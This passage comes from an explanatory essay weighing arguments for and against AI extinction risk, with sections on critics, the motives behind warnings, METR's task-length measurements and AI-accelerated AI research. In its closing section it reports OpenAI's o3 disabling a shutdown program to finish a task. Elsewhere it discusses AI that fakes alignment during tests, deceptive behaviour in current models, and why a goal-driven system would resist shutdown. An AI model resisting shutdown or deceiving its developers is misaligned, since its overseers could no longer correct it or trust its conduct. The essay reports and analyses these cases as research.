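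Richards and colleagues anticipate that an AI might manipulate people into building power plants or using weapons. They recommend teaching the public about AI and developing tools against manipulation, as organisations already do against phishing. Those measures are worth having, but phishing still works after decades of training, and a superintelligent AI would presumably be better at manipulation than the people behind phishing.

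The argument about checkpoints is more convincing. As long as AI needs human workers to make its chips, killing everyone would also destroy the AI, and a fully automated economy would take a long time to build, which would give people points at which to stop. But companies want to automate mines and factories to save money, and nobody is obliged to consider whether the latest automated warehouse is one of those points. An AI that needs people also doesn't have to leave them in charge, and losing control for good would be an existential catastrophe too.

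Richards and colleagues also argue that the more intelligent species doesn't always win, noting that the spread of land plants may have caused a mass extinction in the Devonian period. But this example also shows that a species can wipe out others without planning to. The emus are a similar case. The soldiers failed in 1932, but two smaller kinds of emu on islands off Australia had already died out within decades of European hunters and settlers arriving.

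### Whether AI will spread slowly

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, argue that AI will take decades to transform society even if it advances rapidly. They made this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and think it could eventually automate most intellectual tasks, leaving people to specify what AI should do and to keep control of it.

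They divide the process into stages. In slides of the same title for the World Bank, Narayanan gives an example of each stage and lists what slows it down.

| Stage | What happens | Example | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods | Large language models | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Innovation | Companies turn methods into products | An AI code editor | A product has to work reliably |
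| Adoption | People begin to use the products | Individuals making simple apps | Users have to learn, and risky uses need safety checks |
| Adaptation | Organisations and laws change | Extreme personalisation | Reorganisation, laws and social norms |

Electricity is their main historical example. For almost forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors did little for productivity. Factories gained much more once owners rearranged the buildings around production lines and changed how people worked.

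A good test result may not lead to a good product, as an example from medicine shows. The health-software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool had learned to use signs such as whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which gives little help to doctors who haven't yet noticed the disease.

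Access to AI also doesn't necessarily mean heavy use. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor reported that almost a year after ChatGPT users gained access to "thinking" models, which reason before they answer, fewer than 1% used one on any given day. AI use has grown since, particularly fast in software. The 2025 essay described AI's effect on real software engineering as apparently modest, but a year later some companies were writing very little code by hand.

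Narayanan and Kapoor's separate argument about safety relies on a distinction between capability, which is what an AI system can do, and power, which is the ability to change the world. They accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing. Many safety researchers expect a sufficiently capable AI to gain power whatever people do, so they try to make sure that it has acceptable goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent it from gaining dangerous amounts of power. They borrow methods from ordinary engineering, such as giving each system access only to what its task requires, monitoring it, and building in automatic shut-offs. They argue that a robot that stole paper clips because someone told it to fetch them quickly would fail early tests, and no one would put it in charge of anything important.

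Critics answer that a clever system might behave well in tests and badly later. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models already show some deceptive behaviour, but they regard it as an engineering problem and expect AI to help detect it. That is plausible while the people checking an AI have tools about as capable as the AI, but much less reassuring if one company's newest system is far ahead of any tool available to check it.

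Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a wide gap in ability will open between AI and humans, because they compare AI with people who also use AI. Their critics point to chess, where teams of humans and computers beat computers alone for a while, until the human partner had nothing left to contribute. Narayanan and Kapoor regard chess as unusual because it rewards fast calculation. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people with simple tools at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The prediction about forecasting may soon prove wrong. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, language models had overtaken the median member of the public by spring 2026 and, if the trend continues, will match superforecasters in mid-2027. The prediction about persuasion is harder to test, because few ethics committees would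 approve experiments that try to persuade people to seriously harm themselves.

On policy, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience to non-proliferation. Non-proliferation means keeping dangerous AI in few hands, as governments try to do with nuclear weapons. Resilience means helping society withstand attacks and recover from them. In 2026 the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* set out their reasons. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but the main techniques for building AI are public, and open-weight models follow the best closed ones within months. If a government relies on secrecy, its hospitals may be unprepared when the secret gets out. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather pay experts to find security holes in hospitals and power grids, and screen orders for synthetic DNA to stop would-be bioterrorists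 from buying what a chatbot recommends.

Kapoor and Narayanan were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) whether AI is a normal technology at all. By their account, he accepts that AI will change jobs slowly but thinks its dangers may justify extraordinary government controls. They concede that slow adoption doesn't protect against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to retrain a workforce or wait for a regulator. They also concede that the American government is bad at the patient, coordinated work that resilience requires. In their original essay, they acknowledged a more serious trade-off: encouraging open models would make society more resilient if AI is normal technology, but could release an uncontrollable superintelligence if it isn't.

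Slow adoption may not prevent self-improvement either, because a company can use AI to do AI research without finding customers for it or waiting for hospitals to change their procedures. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in the guide that redesigning an AI can't remove obstacles outside it, such as the need to learn from real use. They add in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

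*AI 2027*, a scenario published in the same month as Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, predicts that AI will take over AI research and that superintelligence will soon follow. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's response to the essay, the writer Scott Alexander puts the start of this loop of self-improvement two to ten years away. He expects the resulting models to make most claims about AI's limits irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor felt that he largely talked past them, since he treated self-improvement as the central question and they had barely discussed it.

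The two teams then found that they agreed on more than they had expected, and in November 2025 they published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk. They used "strong AGI" to mean AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people. Both teams expect AI to behave like a normal technology until strong AGI exists, but expect the result to be far from normal if it arrives within a decade. Both also consider alignment unsolved, want AI kept away from control of critical systems, and think a secret burst of AI self-improvement inside a company could be catastrophic.

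The *AI 2027* team and Narayanan and Kapoor agreed about much of the near future. Neither team would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. Both expected that AI would not be discovering new science independently in early 2029. That now looks too cautious, at least for mathematics, because an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry in 2026. The *AI 2027* team's median dates for strong AGI ranged from 2030 to 2035, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. In July 2026, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project was proposing to delay superintelligence until 2040.

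Narayanan and Kapoor say that nobody should doubt their view because of a new breakthrough or adopt it because of a disappointing model. This follows from their focus on society, but it makes their theory hard to test in the short run. However, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* reports that Narayanan would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked without special setup in 2025 or 2026.

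### Gaps in the case for extinction

Grace, who takes the risk seriously, raises some of the most useful objections. Besides her doubts about speed and power, she questions whether very capable AI would pursue a goal at any cost. An AI that helps a shop make money might behave like a good manager, without trying to seize the world's resources to increase sales. Companies would have reason to prefer such a system, because employers tend to like staff who work predictably.

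A superintelligence's values might also be close enough to ours. AI can learn from many examples what a human face looks like, and the faces it generates rarely lack a nose. It may learn human values just as well. But a system may understand human values perfectly and still not act on them. Grace acknowledges that training could accidentally produce an AI that pretends to share its developers' aims until it is free to pursue its own.

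Grace's neatest objection is that the usual argument for extinction also seems to apply to large corporations, which pursue goals that don't quite match humanity's, are far more capable than any individual, and seek power. They cause plenty of harm but haven't killed everyone. A safety researcher can reply that corporations consist of people, who think at human speed, need a habitable planet and sometimes refuse orders. Grace's point is that the argument then depends on those differences, so people who make it have to spell them out.

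She concluded that "existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern" but saw no good reason to call it overwhelmingly likely. Doubts like hers can greatly lower an estimate of the risk, though perhaps not as far as some sceptics lower it. Someone who starts at 10% would need about ten independent doubts, each halving the estimate, to reach LeCun's figure of 0.01%. Many of the doubts in this section overlap. For instance, if AI can't improve itself quickly, it is also less likely to advance faster than people can check it, so counting both doubts in full would lower the estimate more than the arguments justify.

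## Distrust of the people who give the warnings

Many people reject the warnings before considering the arguments because they distrust the people giving them. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, the blogger Wennerberg (2026) describes asking the technology critic Paris Marx at a book talk why campaigners against AI extinction risk and campaigners against data centres seem so far apart. The audience laughed. People who laugh at such a question tend to suspect that AI companies profit from the fear, that a small subculture invented it, or that it distracts from harm AI already does.

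### Fear as a sales pitch

AI companies need to raise enormous sums, and investors will pay more for a share in a company if they believe it is building the most powerful technology in history. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering trillion-dollar stock-market listings. He argued that even a sincere warning can work as an advertisement, because people who believe AI could wipe out civilisation will also believe it can handle their work emails. Marx (2026) made a similar charge in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*. Gary Marcus has called the pattern "scare, hype, release", and other critics add that strict rules would keep smaller rivals out.

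Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that relies on hype and adds to it. Richard Seymour applies the word to AI in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), but he doesn't doubt that Coxon and Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, believe what they say. Accepting their sincerity makes the charge harder to answer, because a company can benefit from alarm without anyone lying, just by letting its most worried employees speak freely. Coxon said his post was "not a marketing stunt", but it may have helped to sell AI even if he didn't intend it to.

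Ball goes further in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* and treats extinction as a story that the AI industry has imposed. But the industry didn't invent the fear. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that more capable machines would bring "the dominance of the machine" nearer, as Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* recounts, and I. J. Good followed five years later. Neither had an AI company to promote. The industry's money and publicity do help explain why we hear so much about the fear now.

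Companies with the same need for investors also give opposite messages. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) reported that Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah told a Vatican conference that AI might displace human labour "at very large scale", while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thought a jobs apocalypse unlikely. They were talking about jobs rather than extinction, but if predicting harm were plainly the best way to sell AI, Altman would have reason to do it too.

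A warning should still count for less when the person giving it has something to gain. Suppose, with invented figures, that you see a 5% chance of serious danger from AI, and a researcher with nothing to gain warns you about it. If such researchers would warn you 80% of the time when the danger was real and 20% of the time when it wasn't, your estimate should rise to about 17%. If the researcher's employer profits from alarm, and its staff would warn you 80% of the time when the danger was real and 60% of the time when it wasn't, the same warning should raise your estimate only to about 7%.

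The discount applies to claims that you take on trust. If the researcher gives you an argument or an experiment that you can check yourself, the motive matters much less. Seymour, for example, also argues that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat has, so it is a mistake to imagine it secretly pursuing one. That argument is good or bad whatever Anthropic's shares are worth. (A safety researcher might answer that the boat-racing agent had no inner life either, and it still pursued the wrong goal.)

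Coxon spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, so he can report what people there believe, but he has no special authority on whether they are right. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejected the forecast but defended Coxon against people who had lied about how long he worked at Anthropic or called him a Democratic operative without real evidence.

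### A small world with its own habits

The philosopher Émile Torres, one of the harshest critics of the people behind the warnings, thinks the profit motive explains at most about half of what the leading AI companies do. Torres told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the rest comes from a set of beliefs about the future.

Concern about extinction grew within a small network of overlapping groups. Effective altruists try to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible. Rationalists, who gathered around Yudkowsky's writing and the forum LessWrong, try to reason better and form true beliefs. Longtermists give great moral weight to the far future. These groups have their own funders, and their own vocabulary, such as "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

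*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) examines how the AI safety network sustains itself, looking at its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. It concludes that the network is a single "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, and that its members have spread through companies, universities and policy organisations.

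Shazeda Ahmed told Hendrix that the study began in 2022 because Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire, was putting a lot of money into the community. His fund paid for some computer science professors to take a term off teaching, and they treated the money as an ordinary grant without looking into the ideas behind it. The fund closed when his exchange collapsed, but the community kept growing. Ahmed also said she and her colleagues had seen forum users suggest playing down a project's links to effective altruism. An outsider who discovers such an effort is likely to become more suspicious.

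The study describes one community closely, so it can't show that AI safety is more closed than other fields. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) mapped who writes papers with whom in AI safety and in AI ethics, the field that studies harms such as bias. About 83% of the links between co-authors stayed within one field or the other, so ethics researchers also mostly work with people who share their concerns.

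Insularity does make agreement among safety researchers weaker evidence, because people who learned an argument from the same books and forums didn't reach it independently. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by working outside academia, safety researchers may have lost some of its strengths along with its problems. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that they rely less on trust and reputation, and document and publish their evidence so that outsiders can challenge it. The AI Impacts surveys are a partial check on this insularity, because the typical author at mainstream conferences didn't dismiss the risk either.

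Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru criticise the network more harshly. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Several of these include hopes that technology will transform humanity and carry it into space. On *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they trace much of the drive to build AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics movement, and say the people building it use the language of "safety" to evade accountability. Torres, who spent ten years in the movement, adds that some members count our "post-human" descendants as part of humanity, so they could see our species disappear without calling it human extinction.

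Ozy Brennan, who writes from inside the rationalist and effective altruist world, objects in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that Torres treats people who hold one of these beliefs as if they held them all. The TESCREAL label covers both Yudkowsky, who wants AI research to stop, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants it to go faster. Brennan concedes that even these two share assumptions outsiders might miss, such as that human minds aren't special and that the future will soon become very strange. But plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without wanting a post-human future. Brennan considers the real disagreement factual, because someone who thinks AI may kill everyone within 30 years doesn't need an unusual philosophy to be alarmed. Torres accepts that many people at the AI companies reject these ideologies or don't know how close their own views are to them.

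An idea's origins are weak evidence against it. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who developed the statistics of correlation and regression, were committed eugenicists, and researchers now use those methods to measure racial bias in AI.

Stating probabilities causes a lot of the friction. Wennerberg, who assumes that the researchers are sincere, complains that Hubinger gave his estimate of the chance of extinction as if sharing a fun fact. Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, by contrast buried his estimate among the dry qualifications of a long post. He gave a "maybe 20%" chance that misaligned AI would end normal life within a year, whether through death, enslavement or collateral damage such as war. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, Jones (2026) mocks the taste for round numbers.

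Rationalists give probabilities because a forecaster who assigns 10% to each of a hundred events can later check whether about ten of them happened. Nobody can check a single forecast of extinction that way, so listeners mostly learn from it how worried the speaker is. A number is still more informative than "a real risk", which could mean 1% or 50%.

### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

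In 2023 the journal Nature urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) asks in reply why we shouldn't care about both. One answer is that attention, money and lawmakers' time are limited.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk distract people from AI's present harms. Between February and June 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Depending on the experiment, participants then judged whether AI could cause outcomes such as catastrophe, bias and misinformation, how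 likely each was within ten years, and how much it would matter.

Reading about extinction raised participants' ratings of AI's ability to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It didn't consistently reduce their concern about present harms, which they continued to think more likely than catastrophe. In the May experiment, though, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference was not quite statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and it did not appear in the larger June experiment.

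*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay from the concerned side, goes too far in concluding that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The participants read a few short items once and could rate two problems as serious without giving anything up, but a legislative committee with one afternoon for AI has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction between individuals and institutions, and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas make documented harms less visible.

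The evidence about institutions is mostly anecdotal. Hendrix recalled that Senator Chuck Schumer asked everyone at one of his AI forums for their p(doom). Jacob Metcalf of the research institute Data & Society said in the same conversation that effective altruist and longtermist non-profits spent $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress. Neither fact shows what Congress would have done otherwise. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also questions the critics' claim that talk of extinction brings hype and investment. ChatGPT may have brought the investment, which then made more people worry about extinction. The best evidence is against the charge that talk of extinction distracts ordinary readers, but nobody has properly tested whether it distracts governments and funders.

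### What programmers expect of a warning

A programmer who thinks safety researchers are sincere may still find their manner irritating. Programmers have a long tradition of trusting code over credentials. The engineers who write the internet's technical standards have had the motto "rough consensus and running code" since 1992. Open-source programmers let anyone read, change and share their work without asking permission. Many programmers also remember the 1990s, when the US government restricted exports of strong encryption as if it were a weapon. Activists printed encryption source code in a book to get round the rules, and the same kind of encryption now protects online shopping. A company that calls its model too dangerous to share sounds like another gatekeeper to people with that history.

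Many technical people also remember past hype. Jones lists Bill Gates's promise in 2004 that spam would be gone in two years, Mark Zuckerberg's metaverse, and Elon Musk's prediction, fifteen years ago, that a person would walk on Mars within ten years. These failures are weak evidence about AI itself, but someone who has heard many such promises will sensibly ask for more proof of the next one.

Security researchers have the strictest customs for backing up a warning. Someone who claims to have found a hole in a program usually has to produce a proof of concept, a small working attack that other people can run. The finder normally tells the developer in private, often allows about 90 days for a repair, and then publishes. In 2008 Dan Kaminsky found a serious flaw in DNS, the system that turns web names into numerical addresses, and asked other researchers to wait a month for the details.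 Some suspected he was exaggerating, but they vouched for him after he explained the flaw to them privately. Security researchers can therefore tolerate secrecy, but they expect it to end on a known date or independent experts to see the evidence.

Safety researchers can demonstrate smaller failures, such as a model deceiving its users in a test, and a programmer can rerun the test. The claim that such failures could lead to human extinction still depends on argument, because nobody can demonstrate extinction itself.

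### The millennium bug

Some software practitioners have lived through a warning that seemed to come to nothing. Many older programs stored years as two digits and would have treated 2000 as 1900. By common estimates, governments and companies spent at least $300 billion on repairs, and very little broke on January 1, 2000. Much of the public concluded that the experts had exaggerated, while many of the programmers who made the repairs thought their work had prevented the failures. Very little would have broken in either case, so the outcome alone isn't enough to determine who was right.

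Other evidence can help show whether the year 2000 repairs were needed. Before 2000, engineers could set a computer's clock forward and watch a program fail, and they kept records of what they fixed. Some of the faults they missed did harm. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated mothers' ages, so more than 150 women received incorrect Down's syndrome screening results. But Italy prepared much less than Britain or the United States and also had few serious problems, which suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary.

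If AI safety work succeeds, it will look like a response to a false alarm, as the Y2K repairs did. But Y2K had a known cause, a fixed date and repairs that anyone could test. Without those, people could excuse any false alarm by saying that nothing happened because they were careful. Safety researchers would be more convincing if they kept records like those of the Y2K engineers, listing the dangerous behaviours they had found and fixed in enough detail for others to check.

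### What sceptics stand to gain

Sceptics have interests too. LeCun's company is building an alternative to language models, so he benefits if investors think language models have reached a dead end. Andreessen, who in Brennan's summary believes that people who delay AI have blood on their hands, invests in companies that regulation could slow down. Marx was selling a book, and AI ethics researchers compete with safety researchers for grants and lawmakers' time. A developer whose income depends on skills that took twenty years to learn has reason to hope AI won't surpass those skills soon.

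These interests warrant as much scepticism as Anthropic's, but they don't prove anyone wrong either. It also matters whether people held their beliefs before they had a financial stake in them. LeCun had been criticising language models for years before he founded his company, and many of the safety researchers who now earn high salaries at AI companies were worried about AI before those companies existed.

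## The case made by AI safety researchers

Nearly everyone in this dispute has something to gain, so the warnings have to be judged on the argument behind them, which has six steps. Safety researchers mostly agree about the first two and assign very different probabilities to the other four.

| Step | How well established it is in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI's abilities have risen along measurable trends | Observed, mainly on tasks a computer can grade |
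| AI now does part of AI research | Observed at the leading companies |
| This could bring superintelligence sooner | Inferred, with some early measurements |
| No known method reliably aligns such a system | Observed in today's models, inferred for superintelligence |
| Competition discourages caution | Partly observed |
| Loss of control would be permanent | Inferred |

### Progress in hours of human work

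Most tests of AI stop being useful within a few years, because the best models get nearly everything right. Kwa, West and colleagues proposed a measure based on how long a task takes a person in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on software tasks, then has an AI agent attempt each task six times. The agent usually manages the short tasks and fails the long ones. METR fits a curve to these results to find the agent's 50% time horizon, which is the task length at which it has an estimated 50% chance of success.

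The curve has roughly this form:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, an agent with an eight-hour horizon completes two-hour tasks 80% of the time and 32-hour tasks 20% of the time.

The eight hours in an eight-hour horizon refer to how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish much faster. The horizon also doesn't mean that AI can do a day's work in any job. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the tasks come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the people METR times are new to each project, so they take longer than someone who already knows it. The even chance of success is an average across tasks. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17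 minutes. On tasks of around that length, it succeeded every time on a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which the company's research institute published in June 2026, reports that Claude Opus 3 could complete tasks of about four minutes in March 2024. A year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed about an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours. In that second year task length doubled three times, or once every four months, compared with about once every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

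METR then estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, and warned that its test tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. (METR's May figure of 3.1 hours for the same model is its horizon at 80% success.) This growth surprised even people who study it. Cotra forecast in January that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but Opus 4.6 was already halfway there by early March (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

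If the horizon was 16 hours in May 2026 and keeps doubling every four months, it will pass 2,000 hours, about a working year, around September 2028. At the older pace of one doubling every seven months, it will take until mid-2030. These dates assume that the trend continues and that the measure is still meaningful for tasks that long.

The exact values are doubtful. For its January revision of the test, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the times for the rest. The margin of error for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all models alike changes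 the height of the trend line but not its slope.

Equal jumps in task length may not be equal jumps in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models, and found that tasks of about 30 minutes are hardly any harder for AI than tasks of about 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This may explain why the horizon grew so fast in the year after Claude Opus 3, but not the growth since, which has all been on longer tasks.

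A more serious criticism is that METR's tasks are too tidy, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the trend with data from OpenAI and Google on how well agents do the real work of the companies' employees. One extrapolation of METR's chart implied that by September the best models could do 26.7-hour tasks with 80% success. Naam calculates that the real horizon is about 12 minutes in OpenAI's data and 9 minutes in Google's, so the extrapolated figure is 133 times OpenAI's and 177 times Google's.

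Some of this gap may exist because busy researchers sometimes make vague or impossible requests. Naam also had little data from Anthropic, which may be ahead. But a gap of more than a hundredfold is hard to explain by these factors alone, and it fits what practitioners say about their own work.

METR has begun to test messier tasks, and published its newest results on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that progress on some abilities was still exponential, but that models were weaker where a task needed judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Rapid growth on checkable tasks is therefore well established, but it is still unclear how much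 of it carries over to other tasks.

### AI that helps to build AI

Much AI research consists of checkable tasks, so these limits may matter less there. By May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025, and the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that the eightfold figure "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures lines of code and not their value. Kwa (2026), of METR, calculated that eight times the code would still imply more than twice the research output per person if the code was as good and as concise as before, though others at METR disagreed.

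Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The starting code left plenty of room for improvement, so a 52-fold gain is unlikely in real training. The comparison between models is still fair because they all started with the same code.

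Choosing the next step in research is harder for the models. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone off course and asked models to suggest a better next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, it judged the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. Anthropic says of full recursive self-improvement, "We are not there yet," and that it isn't inevitable.

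OpenAI's figures are similarly mixed. *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, describes the company's agents as having reached the level of a research intern, able to carry out well-defined tasks under direction. The agents did 3.1 working days of effort for every day of human work, but people stepped in at least once on more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

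A second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, came out in November. It estimates that in October agents working without help completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied widely between kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, noted that agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training but failed 75% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. A company can't hand a whole project to agents if they fail that often at a necessary part of it.

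Google DeepMind reported in October that it saw no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. A new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and investment.

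About six weeks later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements are hard to reconcile. Kavukcuoglu may have used the term loosely to mean AI that helps scientists design and debug the next model, which is very different from AI that needs little human help.

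The most direct measurement comes from METR, an outside organisation whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current speed-up, and its estimate falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

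Outsiders can't fully check how much AI is speeding up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Benchmark scores also favor the kind of work AI does best. There is good evidence that AI is now speeding up some AI research, but much weaker evidence about the size of the effect.

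### How soon superintelligence could follow

Nobody has observed a speed-up that leads to superintelligence, so from here the argument relies on projection. Suppose that superintelligence is ten years away at the old pace of research. If AI doubles that pace and the pace then stays constant, the work takes five years. If the pace is twice the old one in the first year, four times in the second and eight times in the third, the work takes two and a half years. Which case applies depends on whether each improvement in AI keeps making the next one easier to find, a question Chollet and Yudkowsky argued about in 2017.

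METR found no obvious obstacle that would stop further acceleration over the next year. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that "a naive extrapolation" puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI) less than a year away, and that everyone would probably die if it came that quickly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed a threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning.

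Progress could also slow down. Anthropic says this could happen if chips or electricity run short, or if more training of the present kind can't produce good research judgement. It considers a stall unlikely because none of its measurements has levelled off yet. That is a reasonable view of the next year or two, but trends of this kind usually look steady until shortly before they slow down.

### Why a capable system might have the wrong goals

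Developers train a language model by adjusting billions of numbers until its answers score well, rather than by writing goals into it. They then test how it behaves, but a model can pass those tests without having learned what they meant to teach.

Safety researchers call one form of this goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) describes an example from CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ignored it and ran to the right-hand end anyway. The agent was still good at running and jumping, but it had learned to go right rather than to get the coin. The developers in the boat race had rewarded the wrong thing, but this agent learned a different goal even though the researchers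 had rewarded the right thing.

Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different goals call for some of the same intermediate steps. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. Like Bostrom's paper-clip maker, it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Money, computing power and access to other machines are also useful for almost any goal. A capable system with slightly wrong goals would also have a reason to behave well during tests, because its developers would retrain it if they noticed the flaw.

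The evidence from existing models is ambiguous. In 2025 the non-profit Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes disabled a shutdown program to finish a set of maths problems, in a few cases even after an instruction to allow the shutdown. When researchers at Google DeepMind repeated the test with a clear instruction that shutting down mattered more than finishing, the behaviour disappeared. The model seems to have been confused about which instruction to follow. Such confusion is much less alarming than a drive to survive, but the original test still shows that an AI can resist a shutdown merely because it is trying to complete a task.

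Both sides can cite recent work on alignment training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models in several ways and tested them on fictional dilemmas in which the models might misbehave. Training on cases much like the test improved scores on that test, but not in separate audits. Training a model to advise people about their ethical dilemmas worked better, and cut the model's own misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, and so did training on stories about AIs that behave well.

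So some good behaviour carries over to situations unlike those in training, but unreliably, and developers can't yet predict which training will have this effect. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

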